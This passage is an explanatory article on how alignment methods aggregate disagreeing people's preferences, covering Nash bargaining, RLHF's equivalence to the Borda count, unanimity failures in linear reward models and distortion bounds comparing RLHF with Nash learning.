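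Equal division is a natural fallback when there is something to divide. In an earlier example, two people shared 100 hours of an assistant's time, and maximizing the sum of their utilities gave 80 hours to the one who got twice as much out of any given amount. Maximizing the product of their gains over the fallback gives them 50 hours each, whether the fallback is no time or an equal share. An equal share is harder to define for something like a chatbot's tone.

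Another approach uses what people would do if they couldn't bargain as the fallback. Bob gains nothing by destroying Alice's savings, so he would presumably leave them alone, and the two would split the dollar evenly. But this gives him a reason to pretend that he would enjoy destroying them. There may also be several stable ways for self-interested people to behave, and then someone has to choose one. Using what each person can guarantee for themselves as the fallback wouldn't help Alice, because she can't guarantee that her savings are safe.

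*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes a way to make threats less harmful without changing the fallback. Developers give an AI agent an extra goal of preventing some event that its owner doesn't mind, and the agent responds to threats of that event as it does to real ones. An extorter can then threaten the harmless event instead, so less damage follows if bargaining fails. The agent still gives in as often as before, unless its developers also make it resist real threats.

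### The product in AI alignment

In AI alignment, "Nash" often refers to Nash equilibrium rather than Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities. Methods like the one in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) treat alignment as a game between two players and look for an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists bargaining among the objectives that researchers use to aggregate the preferences of groups in conflict. *Who Should We Listen to More?* describes an early method by Zhong and colleagues (2024), which learns a separate reward for each party and then optimises a single policy for the sum, product or minimum of those rewards.

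*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses the product to write statements on behalf of a group. A person's utility for a statement is the probability that a language model representing that person would write it. The method finds the lottery over statements that maximises the product of expected utilities. This guarantees that no subgroup could do better with its proportional share of the probability. Suppose seven people want one statement, three want another, and nobody gets any utility from the other side's. Maximising the sum always selects the majority's statement, while maximising the product gives the minority's a 30% chance. In a small simulation, maximising the product passed Blair and Larson's test of this guarantee and maximising the sum failed. But the guarantee applies only before the draw, and in this example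 there is a 30% chance that seven people out of ten will get a statement they don't want. To produce a single statement, Blair and Larson maximise the lowest utility instead.

Developers may also end up maximizing the product without intending to. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a model that developers repeatedly retrain on outputs selected by groups with different preferences. When two groups' favourite outputs are far enough apart, each group's share of the final outputs equals its weight in the selection, which is the split that maximizes a weighted product.

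*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) guides automated negotiators toward Nash's solution because models that imitate human negotiators also copy their biases and inequalities of power. This should reduce biases such as fixating on the first offer. But if one side's power gives it a much better fallback, Nash's solution preserves that advantage too.

Researchers who use the product only as a score still have to choose a zero. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses an offset of 5. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure from the bottom of each scale and train a small language model to maximise √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Half of U is answer quality, and the rest rewards a suitable length and not making the user wait through long reasoning. L is 40% answer quality, 20% length, and 40% following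 the required format and reasoning correctly about payoffs. These are all things the developers want from the model, and none of them measures what is good or bad for the model itself.

Zhu and colleagues chose the product because it falls to zero if either side gets nothing and rewards improving whichever score is lower. Their model scored on average 7.2% higher on √(U × L) than the best alternative on each dataset, which is unsurprising since it was trained to maximise this. It also had a higher U + L than a model trained on the sum on all four datasets, averaging 1.29 against 1.23. A model trained perfectly on the sum couldn't score lower on U + L, so part of the improvement probably reflects how well the training worked. Three human raters preferred the model's answers to those of two simpler versions, but they didn't rate answers from the model trained on the sum. The system prompt used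 in training also told the model to pick the strategy with the greatest sum of the two payoffs.

Treating the model as a second party can leave the user much worse off. A reply with U at 0.9 and L at 0.3 scores 0.52, so training favours one with both at 0.55. GTAlign also lets a provider change the payoffs while the model is answering, for instance to favour shorter replies when users pay a flat fee. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that providers could use this to put profit ahead of users, but answer that the payoffs can be inspected and that the score approaches zero if the user's welfare does. The second safeguard is weak, because a reply with U at 0.4 still scores 0.6 if L is 0.9.

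## The voting rule inside training on human comparisons

Zhu and colleagues chose to maximise a product, but developers who use standard RLHF don't usually choose a welfare function. Fitting one reward model to annotators who disagree still combines their preferences, and under idealised conditions it does so by Borda count.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

As a reminder, the Bradley-Terry formula uses the replies' scores, r, to predict that an annotator prefers reply y to reply z with probability

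q(y, z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Whenever an annotator prefers y to z, the reward model incurs a loss of −log q(y, z), which grows as the probability the model assigned to that choice falls. Training finds the scores that minimize the total loss.

Suppose we have unlimited comparisons for one prompt, every pair of replies comes up equally often, and the model can give each reply any score. Let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Halpern and colleagues set out a short proof:

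1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the average loss on the pair y and z at a rate of q(y, z) − p(y, z). The change helps if the model predicts too few wins for y and hurts if it predicts too many.
2. At the lowest total loss, no small change to r(y) can help, so these differences must add up to zero across all of y's rivals. The predicted wins for y therefore equal its actual wins in total, though not necessarily against each rival.
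3. If y has a higher score than w, the formula predicts that y does better than w against every other reply and also wins more than half of their direct comparisons. So y has more predicted wins than w, and by the second step it has more actual wins too.

A reply's total wins are its Borda count, so the reward model ranks replies by Borda count.

If one reply wins every comparison, no finite score is high enough to fit the data, so developers add a small penalty for large scores. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that with this penalty, each reply's actual win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a fixed multiple of its score. Both terms rise with the score, so ranking replies by score still gives the same order as the Borda count.

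The equation in the second step goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They assumed that it correctly described how people choose. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues came closest to the general result, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied that result to RLHF. It calls an annotator's identity "hidden context" because the identity affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model.

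### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this means when people disagree. Five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red beats green five times and blue twice, for a Borda count of 7. Blue beats each of the others three times, for a count of 6, and green beats blue twice, for a count of 2. Red therefore scores highest, although three of the five people like blue best.

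If we set green's score to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for blue and 1.55 for red. The next table compares the resulting predictions with people's actual preferences.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first colour | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model underestimates red against green and overestimates it against blue by the same amount, so red's total is correct. Training the language model then magnifies red's small lead. If the three colours start out equally likely and the strength setting is 10, as in the earlier example of the message about loss, the trained language model answers "red" about 95% of the time.

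Without green, the fitted scores would favour blue, so adding a colour that nobody likes best changes the winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a serious fault and recommend a different rule, maximal lotteries, which would choose blue. But including green shows that the people who like blue best all put red second, while those who like red best put blue last. If each step down a ranking means one point less for that person, red has the higher total. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support, but can reward bland replies.

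### Choices that change the rule

How often a reply wins depends on which other replies the developer compares it with. If the developer draws colours at random, with red and blue equally common, red gets the higher score only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Language models make the mix harder to control because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. If the list has four nearly identical shades of blue instead of one, and people are evenly split between the shades, each shade wins 54% of its comparisons and red wins 52%. Blue now comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

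Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and they propose a weighted version that isn't. Each reply's weight is the share of the space of possible replies that lies closer to it than to any other reply on the list, so the four shades of blue would split one colour's weight between them. In a test with AI-generated answers to a single prompt, adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. However, the method requires someone to choose a measure of closeness, and its guarantee assumes that similar replies are about equally good, which may not hold for two replies that differ only by the word "not".

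Developers sometimes ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, which also changes the voting rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward model then applies the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in majority votes. The proof is the same as before, except that p is now 1 if the majority prefers y and 0 if it prefers z. Blue beats both other colours and red beats only green, so blue comes first. This respects majorities, but it treats a 51% majority as if everyone agreed. For the message about loss, the data would no longer include the answers of the 40% who preferred the religious reply.

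Xiao and colleagues point out that when only one annotator labels each pair, which is common because a second label doubles the cost, every recorded share is already 0% or 100%. Ordinary RLHF then applies the Copeland rule to the recorded labels, and gives the highest score to any reply that wins all its comparisons. They suggest this is one reason RLHF works well in practice. But the winner in the labels may not be the population's favourite. If we pick one of the five people at random to label each pair of colours, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time and blue wins both of its own 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts would presumably average out some of this luck and move back towards the Borda count.

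People who label more comparisons also have more votes. If the 40% of annotators who prefer the religious reply each label twice as many comparisons as the others, they supply 57% of the labels, and the religious reply gets the higher score. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists this among the ways RLHF differs from an election. Voters in an election usually all judge the same short list of candidates, but each annotator sees only a few replies, and nothing guarantees which annotators judge which replies. One group could label most of the comparisons on medicine and almost none of those on politics.

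Pooling comparisons that annotators made for different purposes has a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each reply and judged replies by the bottom of the range, which penalises replies that divide the annotators. This reduced the figure from 25% to 13%, and the model was only slightly less accurate about which harmless replies were helpful.

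### Answering as a random annotator would

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a result that seems to conflict with the Borda theorem. In their model, a system repeatedly chooses between two options. Each person's utility and the reward model's score are weighted sums of the same features of an option. The system picks each option with the probability that the reward model predicts. If the mix of choices is the same in use as in training, each person's expected welfare under pooled RLHF is the same as under a system that answers each question by drawing an annotator at random and doing what that annotator would do.

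The colours fit this model if we treat each colour as a separate feature. Suppose a system answers each of the three possible questions once. A randomly drawn person would choose red 1.4 times on average, blue 1.2 times and green 0.4 times. The reward model's predictions give 0.82 + 0.58 = 1.4 for red, and they also match for blue and green. The two systems answer individual questions differently, but they deliver the same amount of each colour, so everyone's expected utility is the same.

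This repeats the second step of the Borda proof. Training makes each reply's predicted wins match its actual wins, and in the more general model it does the same for each feature. The two results differ in what they assume about how the system uses the scores.

| | Borda theorem | Random-annotator result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Any score for each reply | Weighted sum of fixed features |
| What people have | Rankings | Utilities that depend on the same features |
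| Choices in use | No assumption | Same mix as in training |
| How the system acts | No assumption, but strong training favours the top score | Picks between two options with the predicted probabilities |
| Conclusion | How the scores rank replies | Each person's expected welfare |

Compared with the random annotator, a system that always picks the higher-scoring colour helps some people and hurts others. Suppose each person gets 10 points from their favourite colour, 1 from their second choice and 0 from their last. Over the three questions, the random annotator gives someone who likes blue best 13.4 points on average, and someone who likes red best 14.4. The system that always picks the higher-scoring colour chooses red twice and blue once, so the person who likes blue best gets 12 points and the person who likes red best gets 20.

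The voting rule also affects whether people can gain by lying. Your answers affect a random-annotator system only when it draws you, so you can't gain by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the same is true of RLHF in their model when annotators always choose the option they prefer. But if the system picks the colour with the highest Borda count, two of the people who like blue best could make it win by falsely ranking red last. Red's count would fall to 5, below blue's 6.

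The Borda theorem seems the better guide to what a chatbot does, because a chatbot has to write a reply rather than pick one of two, and training pushes it towards high scores. The random-annotator result is more relevant to systems that make the same kind of choice many times, such as those that allocate donated food, provided nobody sharpens the probabilities.

### When the scores overrule everyone

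If every reply can have its own score, RLHF never reverses a unanimous preference. When everyone prefers y to z, anyone who ranks z above a third reply also ranks y above it. So y does at least as well as z against every other reply, and it wins every direct comparison with z.

Real reward models also have to score replies that nobody has compared, so they calculate each score from the reply's features. This limits which rankings they can produce. For example, a model whose score is proportional to length can rank the longest or the shortest reply first, but never one in between.

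Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this restriction can be enough to overrule everyone. They assume that both the annotators' preferences and the reward model's scores are weighted sums of the same fixed features. Fitting the scores with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can still rank z above y when every annotator prefers y. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains a wrong value, but that correcting it saves the theorem.)

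Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem using an example with only one annotator. In a version with specific numbers, the annotator's utility is a reply's warmth score plus half its detail score.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
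| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Suppose training limits the weights so that their squares must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve reply a, which differs from the others mainly in how detailed it is. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail and ranks b above c, although the annotator prefers c.

Without a limit on the weights, larger weights would fix this error. But large weights make the model's predictions confident, and when annotators disagree, every confident prediction is badly wrong about some of them, which raises the training loss. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small, much as an explicit limit would. In Ge and colleagues' proof, two groups disagree about almost everything, and the model fits those disputed comparisons by getting wrong the one kind on which the groups agree.

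The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often. Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, and the reversed pair in the proof has almost identical features, so many errors of this kind might be harmless. But a small difference in features can matter a lot to people, as when two replies recommend different doses of a drug. Hollender and Kraiczy think the theorem is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, a reply that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher score.

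Ge and colleagues prove that if each reply's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, any rule that uses only which of two replies most annotators prefer will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Their solution ranks replies from the top down. For each place, it takes the replies that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other replies by majority vote. This always produces a ranking if each annotator's own ranking comes from such weights, because any one annotator's ranking respects every unanimous preference.

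Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate adjustment to each reply's score and look for the smallest adjustments that respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as their method can keep without a cycle. The adjustments don't help with new replies, so a second version also penalises the feature-based part of the score for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the feature-based part alone violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a standard fit.

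More flexible reward models don't remove the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or if it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its weights. They expect the same for deeper networks but haven't proved it.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with the data. The difference between two compared replies' features has a direction and a length. If these differences cover every direction equally and all have the same length, a fitted weighted sum respects unanimous preferences, even about replies that weren't in the training data. Rescaling the lengths is easy, but covering every direction could require a lot of new data. Majority preferences can still lose under these conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If two groups want different things and the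 majority always wins, the result switches completely when one group grows from 49% to 51%.

### Is RLHF utilitarian?

Standard RLHF resembles utilitarianism in that it averages over people and, if they all label the same comparisons, counts them equally. But it averages ranks rather than utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reply's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Like range normalisation, this puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also discards the distances between options.

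Suppose policies A, B and C are worth (10, 9, 1), (8, 7, 3) and (4, 4, 4) to three people. Their Borda counts are 4, 3 and 2, so RLHF ranks A first, as does the sum. If A were worth −100 to person 3 instead of 1, the sum would rank B first. RLHF would still rank A first, because person 3 already ranked A last and the Borda counts would not change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users lose one point of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 50, including it raises average utility by 9.2 points, but four out of five annotators vote against it. However, ignoring strength of preference stops a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result, and the researchers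 think such dominance could be dangerous.

The Borda count ranks replies by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every reply. This might be roughly true when people differ mostly because of random errors in judging which reply is clearer. It isn't true of the Pell Grant reply, which matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest.

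Better statistics can't fully recover how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose more consistently when they care more, so the data contain some information about strength of preference. But the data barely distinguish strong preferences from much stronger ones, because someone who prefers y by five points already chooses it 99% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 50 can hardly choose it more often. If one person prefers y by five points and another prefers z by five, each reply wins half the time. If the first person's preference grows to 50 points, y's share rises only from 50% to 50.3%, while its average advantage over z rises from zero to 22.5 points. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two people, two replies and unlimited data, no method of learning from pooled comparisons can recover average utilities for every possible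 population.

RLHF is utilitarian only in that it adds up everyone's votes and weights them equally. To maximise total utility, developers would also need to know how much each vote matters to the person who casts it.

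## How close training on comparisons comes to the greatest total

A strong preference and a much stronger one produce nearly the same votes, so a reply can win most of its comparisons whether it raises or lowers total utility. Suppose that in each of two groups, three people compare a new reply with an old one.

| | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 3 | New reply's share of votes | Change in total utility |
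|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Gain 1 each | Loses 1.46 | 55% | +0.54 |
| Second group | Gain 1.5 each | Loses 4.19 | 55% | −1.19 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, persons 1 and 2 in the first group each choose the new reply 73% of the time and person 3 chooses it 19% of the time, for an average of 55%. In the second group the figures are 82% and 1.5%, and the average is also 55%. So a developer who sees only the pooled votes can't tell the groups apart, however many votes there are.

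Persons 1 and 2 each gain half a point more in the second group than in the first, which makes each of them about 9 percentage points more likely to choose the new reply. Person 3 loses a further 2.7 points, but the curve that links utility to votes is flatter there, so their chance of choosing it falls by only 17 percentage points and the changes cancel out. Halpern and colleagues note that such examples exist unless the link between utility and votes is a straight line. If each point of utility always added the same amount to the chance of a vote, win rates would show which reply had the greater total.

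### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much utility this can cost. They define a training method's distortion as the largest possible value, over all populations of users, of

(greatest achievable average utility) / (average utility under the method)

The method gets unlimited comparisons, and the greatest achievable average is the one it could have reached with access to everyone's utilities. For a fixed population, the ratio of averages equals the ratio of totals. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the utility it could have had.

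Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person with utility function u prefers reply y to reply z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(y) − u(z))))

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If someone choosing between the best and worst possible replies picks the worst reply 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The examples below use that value.

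### A limit on every method

If each person answers only one question, Gölz and colleagues prove, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is close to β/2 when β is large, and it is 2.34 when β is 4.6.

The proof uses a population whose votes contain no information about which reply has the highest average utility. Suppose 19% of people value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority choose the special reply over another 99% of the time and the majority choose it 39% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between two of the other replies also split evenly, because each person values those replies equally. The special reply has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but a method that uses only the comparisons can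 do no better than guess which reply is special. With a long list of replies, the guess will nearly always be wrong.

In this example, the best reply is 2.3 times as good as the others. The ratio approaches 2.34 as the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero. But the minority also has to shrink to keep the votes even, and then the best reply's average utility is close to zero, so there is little utility to lose when the ratio is worst.

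Noisy choices help here, because if people always chose the reply they preferred, however slightly, their votes would contain no information about how strongly they preferred it. In older work on voting that makes this assumption, the distortion of every rule grows with the number of options, and the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

If people answer two or more questions each, a sophisticated method could look for patterns within each person's answers. But the same bound still applies to any method that avoids choosing a reply that would lose to every other reply in a majority vote. A slight change to the example makes the special reply lose to every other reply, although it still has the greatest average utility. Most well-regarded voting rules avoid such replies, including the Borda count, which RLHF follows when it has no penalty for drifting from the base model.

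### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery chooses randomly between replies so that no other lottery can beat it more than half the time, when each lottery independently draws a reply and a randomly chosen annotator picks the one they prefer. If one reply beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. In the earlier cycle, where three policies each lost to another by two votes to one, each policy gets a one-in-three chance. Adding an exact copy of a reply does no harm, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can still change the lottery.

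Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a model to win this game against versions of itself, without fitting a score to each reply. They penalize both sides for drifting from the base model and aim for a Nash equilibrium (unrelated to Nash welfare), where neither side can do better by changing its replies.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion exactly matches the limit for every method. Their proof relies on an inequality for any two models x and y, where U is average utility:

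(x's win rate against y) − ½ ≤ β × (L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y))

L is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at its steepest point, and equals ¼. ℓ is the curve's average slope between a gap of zero and the largest possible gap, and is about 0.107 when β is 4.6. A model at equilibrium wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the model with the greatest average utility, even though nobody knows which one that is. If x is the equilibrium model and y is the best one, the left side of the inequality is at least zero, so L × U(x) must be at least ℓ × U(y). The best model's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the equilibrium model's, which is 2.34 times here.

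RLHF's scores depend on how each reply does against a typical rival rather than the best one. The proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, so the upper bound is the square of 2.34, or about 5.5. The table gives approximate results for large β. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | No limit on drift from the base model | Limit on drift |
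|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF, but it can still produce a lower total utility. In the earlier colour example, two people ranked the colours red, green, blue and three ranked them blue, red, green. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. With β at 4.6, blue wins 55% of its comparisons with red and 63% of those with green, so Nash learning always answers "blue", which gives a total utility of 3. RLHF without a limit on drift answers "red", which gives 3.5.

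### Where the compared replies come from

The exponential result for RLHF looks alarming because developers almost always limit how far a model may drift. It arises in situations like the following example, which has three replies and two kinds of people.

| Reply | Value to 96% of people | Value to 4% of people | Average utility | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
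| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | |

Reply a is much better than b on average and wins 69% of their direct comparisons. But suppose c appears in the comparison data thousands of times as often as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how they do against c, and b gets the higher score. This matters when training can't make the model answer with c. Suppose the base model writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c, and the limit on drift lets training choose freely between a and b but keeps c out of reach. RLHF then makes the model answer with b, and people get 0.04 on average when they could have had 0.19. Gölz and colleagues construct a series of such cases in which the ratio between these two averages grows exponentially with β. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the direct result between a and b.

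If developers also choose which replies to pair, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues think this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes, because the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

The example depends on a mismatch between the replies that annotators compare and the replies that the base model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without that mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more favourable result for RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before they are used to train the language model. When the compared replies come from the base model itself, the distortion is at most a constant times β. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

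*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) states that this theorem assumes the developer draws both replies in every comparison independently from the base model and has unlimited comparisons, and that β is at least 1. The paper also notes that the result doesn't give RLHF the exact factor that Nash learning achieves.

Clipping departs from the version of RLHF that Gölz and colleagues studied, but the difference in results is due to the assumption about where replies come from. If the comparisons in the example came from the base model, nearly all of them would be between a and b. Reply a would win 69% of these and get the higher score, so RLHF would choose correctly.

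Oko and colleagues find that when there is a mismatch, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β and to the logarithm of the mismatch over a representative range of penalties. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The example fits this description, since if the base model wrote c just once in a million replies, the same limit on drift would let RLHF raise c's share to about 7%. People would then get an average utility of 0.16, compared with a best possible 0.21.

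This is a good defence of RLHF for developers who collect comparisons between replies from the model they are about to train. It applies less well when they reuse comparisons of other models' replies. It also conflicts with the aim of revealing neglected preferences, because the deliberately varied replies that Zhang and colleagues used for that purpose create a mismatch with the base model.

### The sign estimator

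Some researchers try to find the greatest total by adding an assumption about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues, for example, propose the sign estimator, which counts a reward model's wrong predictions and, unlike the standard training loss, ignores how confident they were. It looks for scores whose order agrees with as many of the recorded choices as possible, so only the sign of the gap between two scores matters.

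Training on comparisons recovers the order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every way of departing from the average, the opposite departure is equally common. If two replies have the same average utility, symmetry ensures that the people who prefer one are matched by people who prefer the other just as strongly, so each reply wins half the time. Raising a reply's utility for everyone raises its win rate, so the reply with the higher average wins more than half the time. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores then rank replies by average utility.

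Standard RLHF can fail even when people's differences are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues show that in one idealised case, it learns an average of people's preferences, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. The variance is 0.25 for someone torn evenly between two replies and 0.0099 for someone who chooses the same reply 99% of the time, so the undecided person gets about 25 times the weight. People with stronger preferences still have more influence per unit of weight, but beyond some point, even stronger preferences add almost nothing to their total influence.

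Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people modelled on real ones, so they knew the simulated people's true utilities. They did not make the differences between these people symmetric. When average preferences are represented as a direction, standard RLHF's estimate was off by 63° and the sign estimator's by 41°. The share of comparisons on which the learned scores disagreed with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. This is a useful improvement from a small change that doesn't require developers to record who made which choice. However, the method learns slowly. For reward models that add up weighted features, the proven rate implies that halving the error can take eight times as much data.

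The symmetry assumption also excludes the cases that cause the most concern. In both groups at the start of this section, the new reply wins 55% of the votes, so the sign estimator would prefer it. Aouad and colleagues criticise RLHF with a similar example, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one reply and 30% strongly oppose it. RLHF chooses that reply however strong the opposition is, but so does the sign estimator, because the reply always wins at least 51% of the votes.

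### What distortion leaves out

Distortion measures how far a method falls short of the greatest total, so it is useful only to someone who wants the greatest total. Policies A, B and C gave three people utilities of (10, 9, 1), (8, 7, 3) and (4, 4, 4). Dividing the best sum by each policy's sum gives ratios of 1 for A, 1.11 for B and 1.67 for C. The same calculation with each policy's minimum utility gives 4 for A, 1.33 for B and 1 for C. Gölz and colleagues accept that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population, and leave measures of fairness to later work.

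Measuring distortion also requires more information about utilities than ranking options by their sum. Moving a person's zero doesn't change the ranking, but it does change distortion, which is a ratio of sums. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, so more consistent choices are treated as having higher stakes, as in the example of spelling and medical advice.

Particular groups can lose out even when the average is high. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one choice per person and trained several methods on those choices. They then used other people's ratings to measure the results for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. For each group, they compared each method's result with that of the best fixed mix of coffees for that group.

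Nash learning had an average worst-group ratio of 1.28. Serving the four coffees at random did better, with 1.12. Training a single mix for everyone raised the population's average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues' method, which varies the mix according to the groups a person belongs to, had a ratio of 1.08. They prove that it can give every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and that a group's ratio approaches 1 if its members share a favourite that the limit on drift allows.

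These losses are much smaller than the theory's worst cases. The theory's guarantees don't apply to this test, because the simulated people chose without noise. But each method had to stay fairly close to a random mix of coffees, which limited how badly it could do. People have more to lose when an assistant answers questions about medicine or religion.

### Asking each person for more

When each person gives one comparison, a developer will find it even harder to protect the worst off or to maximise the product of utilities. Suppose an assistant can answer with a joke, a plain reply or a brief one. In one population, the plain and brief replies are worth 2 to everyone, while the joke is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. In another population, the values of the joke and the plain reply are swapped.

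All three replies have the same average utility in both populations, so a utilitarian ranks them equally. The minimum and the product favour the plain reply over the joke in the first population and the reverse in the second. But every reply wins half of its comparisons in both populations, because pooled votes are the same whether everyone is indifferent or half the people strongly prefer one reply and half strongly prefer the other.

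Two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases. Suppose each person compares the joke with both of the other replies, β is 1, and random errors in the two answers are independent. If the joke divides people, those who like it tend to choose it twice and those who dislike it tend to reject it twice, so 61% of people either choose it both times or reject it both times. If everyone values the joke equally and the plain reply is the divisive one, the figure is 50%.

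Asking people to pick the best of three replies also works, because each answer compares the chosen reply with two others at once. If the joke divides people, its supporters pick it 58% of the time and its opponents 16%. Overall, people pick the joke 37% of the time and each of the other two replies 32%. If the plain reply divides people instead, they pick that one 37% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues describe more general results of this kind. Papers led by Keertana Chidambaram and Luise Ge show that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A developer could then maximise any welfare function. A paper led by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri shows that, under certain conditions, best-of-three questions can recover almost everything about the distribution of utilities. Developers could also record how long people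 take to answer, which gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

These methods still require comparing people, because adding a constant to one person's utilities changes none of that person's answers. In the example, the minimum depends on assuming that the brief reply is worth 2 to everyone. Chidambaram's and Ge's papers assume that utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features, which fixes a common zero because a reply with none of those features is worth nothing to anybody. Richer questions can reveal how people's preferences vary, but a developer who wants to prioritize the worst-off people still has to justify that zero.

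## What different welfare functions do to models and to the people they serve

When each person answers many questions, researchers can estimate everyone's preferences and compare what different rules would do for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this with four sets of real choices. Survey respondents chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and people involved with a food charity chose which of two recipients should get a donation. Players of Moral Machine, an online collection of trolley problems, chose which of two groups should live. In the fourth set, 2,387 of the annotators whom Zhang and colleagues recruited in five countries compared chatbot replies.

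The researchers described each option by between 5 and 20 features, such as how long a patient has waited or how far away a recipient is, and fitted each person's utility as a weighted sum of those features. They set each person's zero at the utility that person could expect if the system flipped a coin between the two options. Anyone with a negative score would therefore be better off if the system ignored everyone's preferences and flipped the coin.

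### Who gains and who loses

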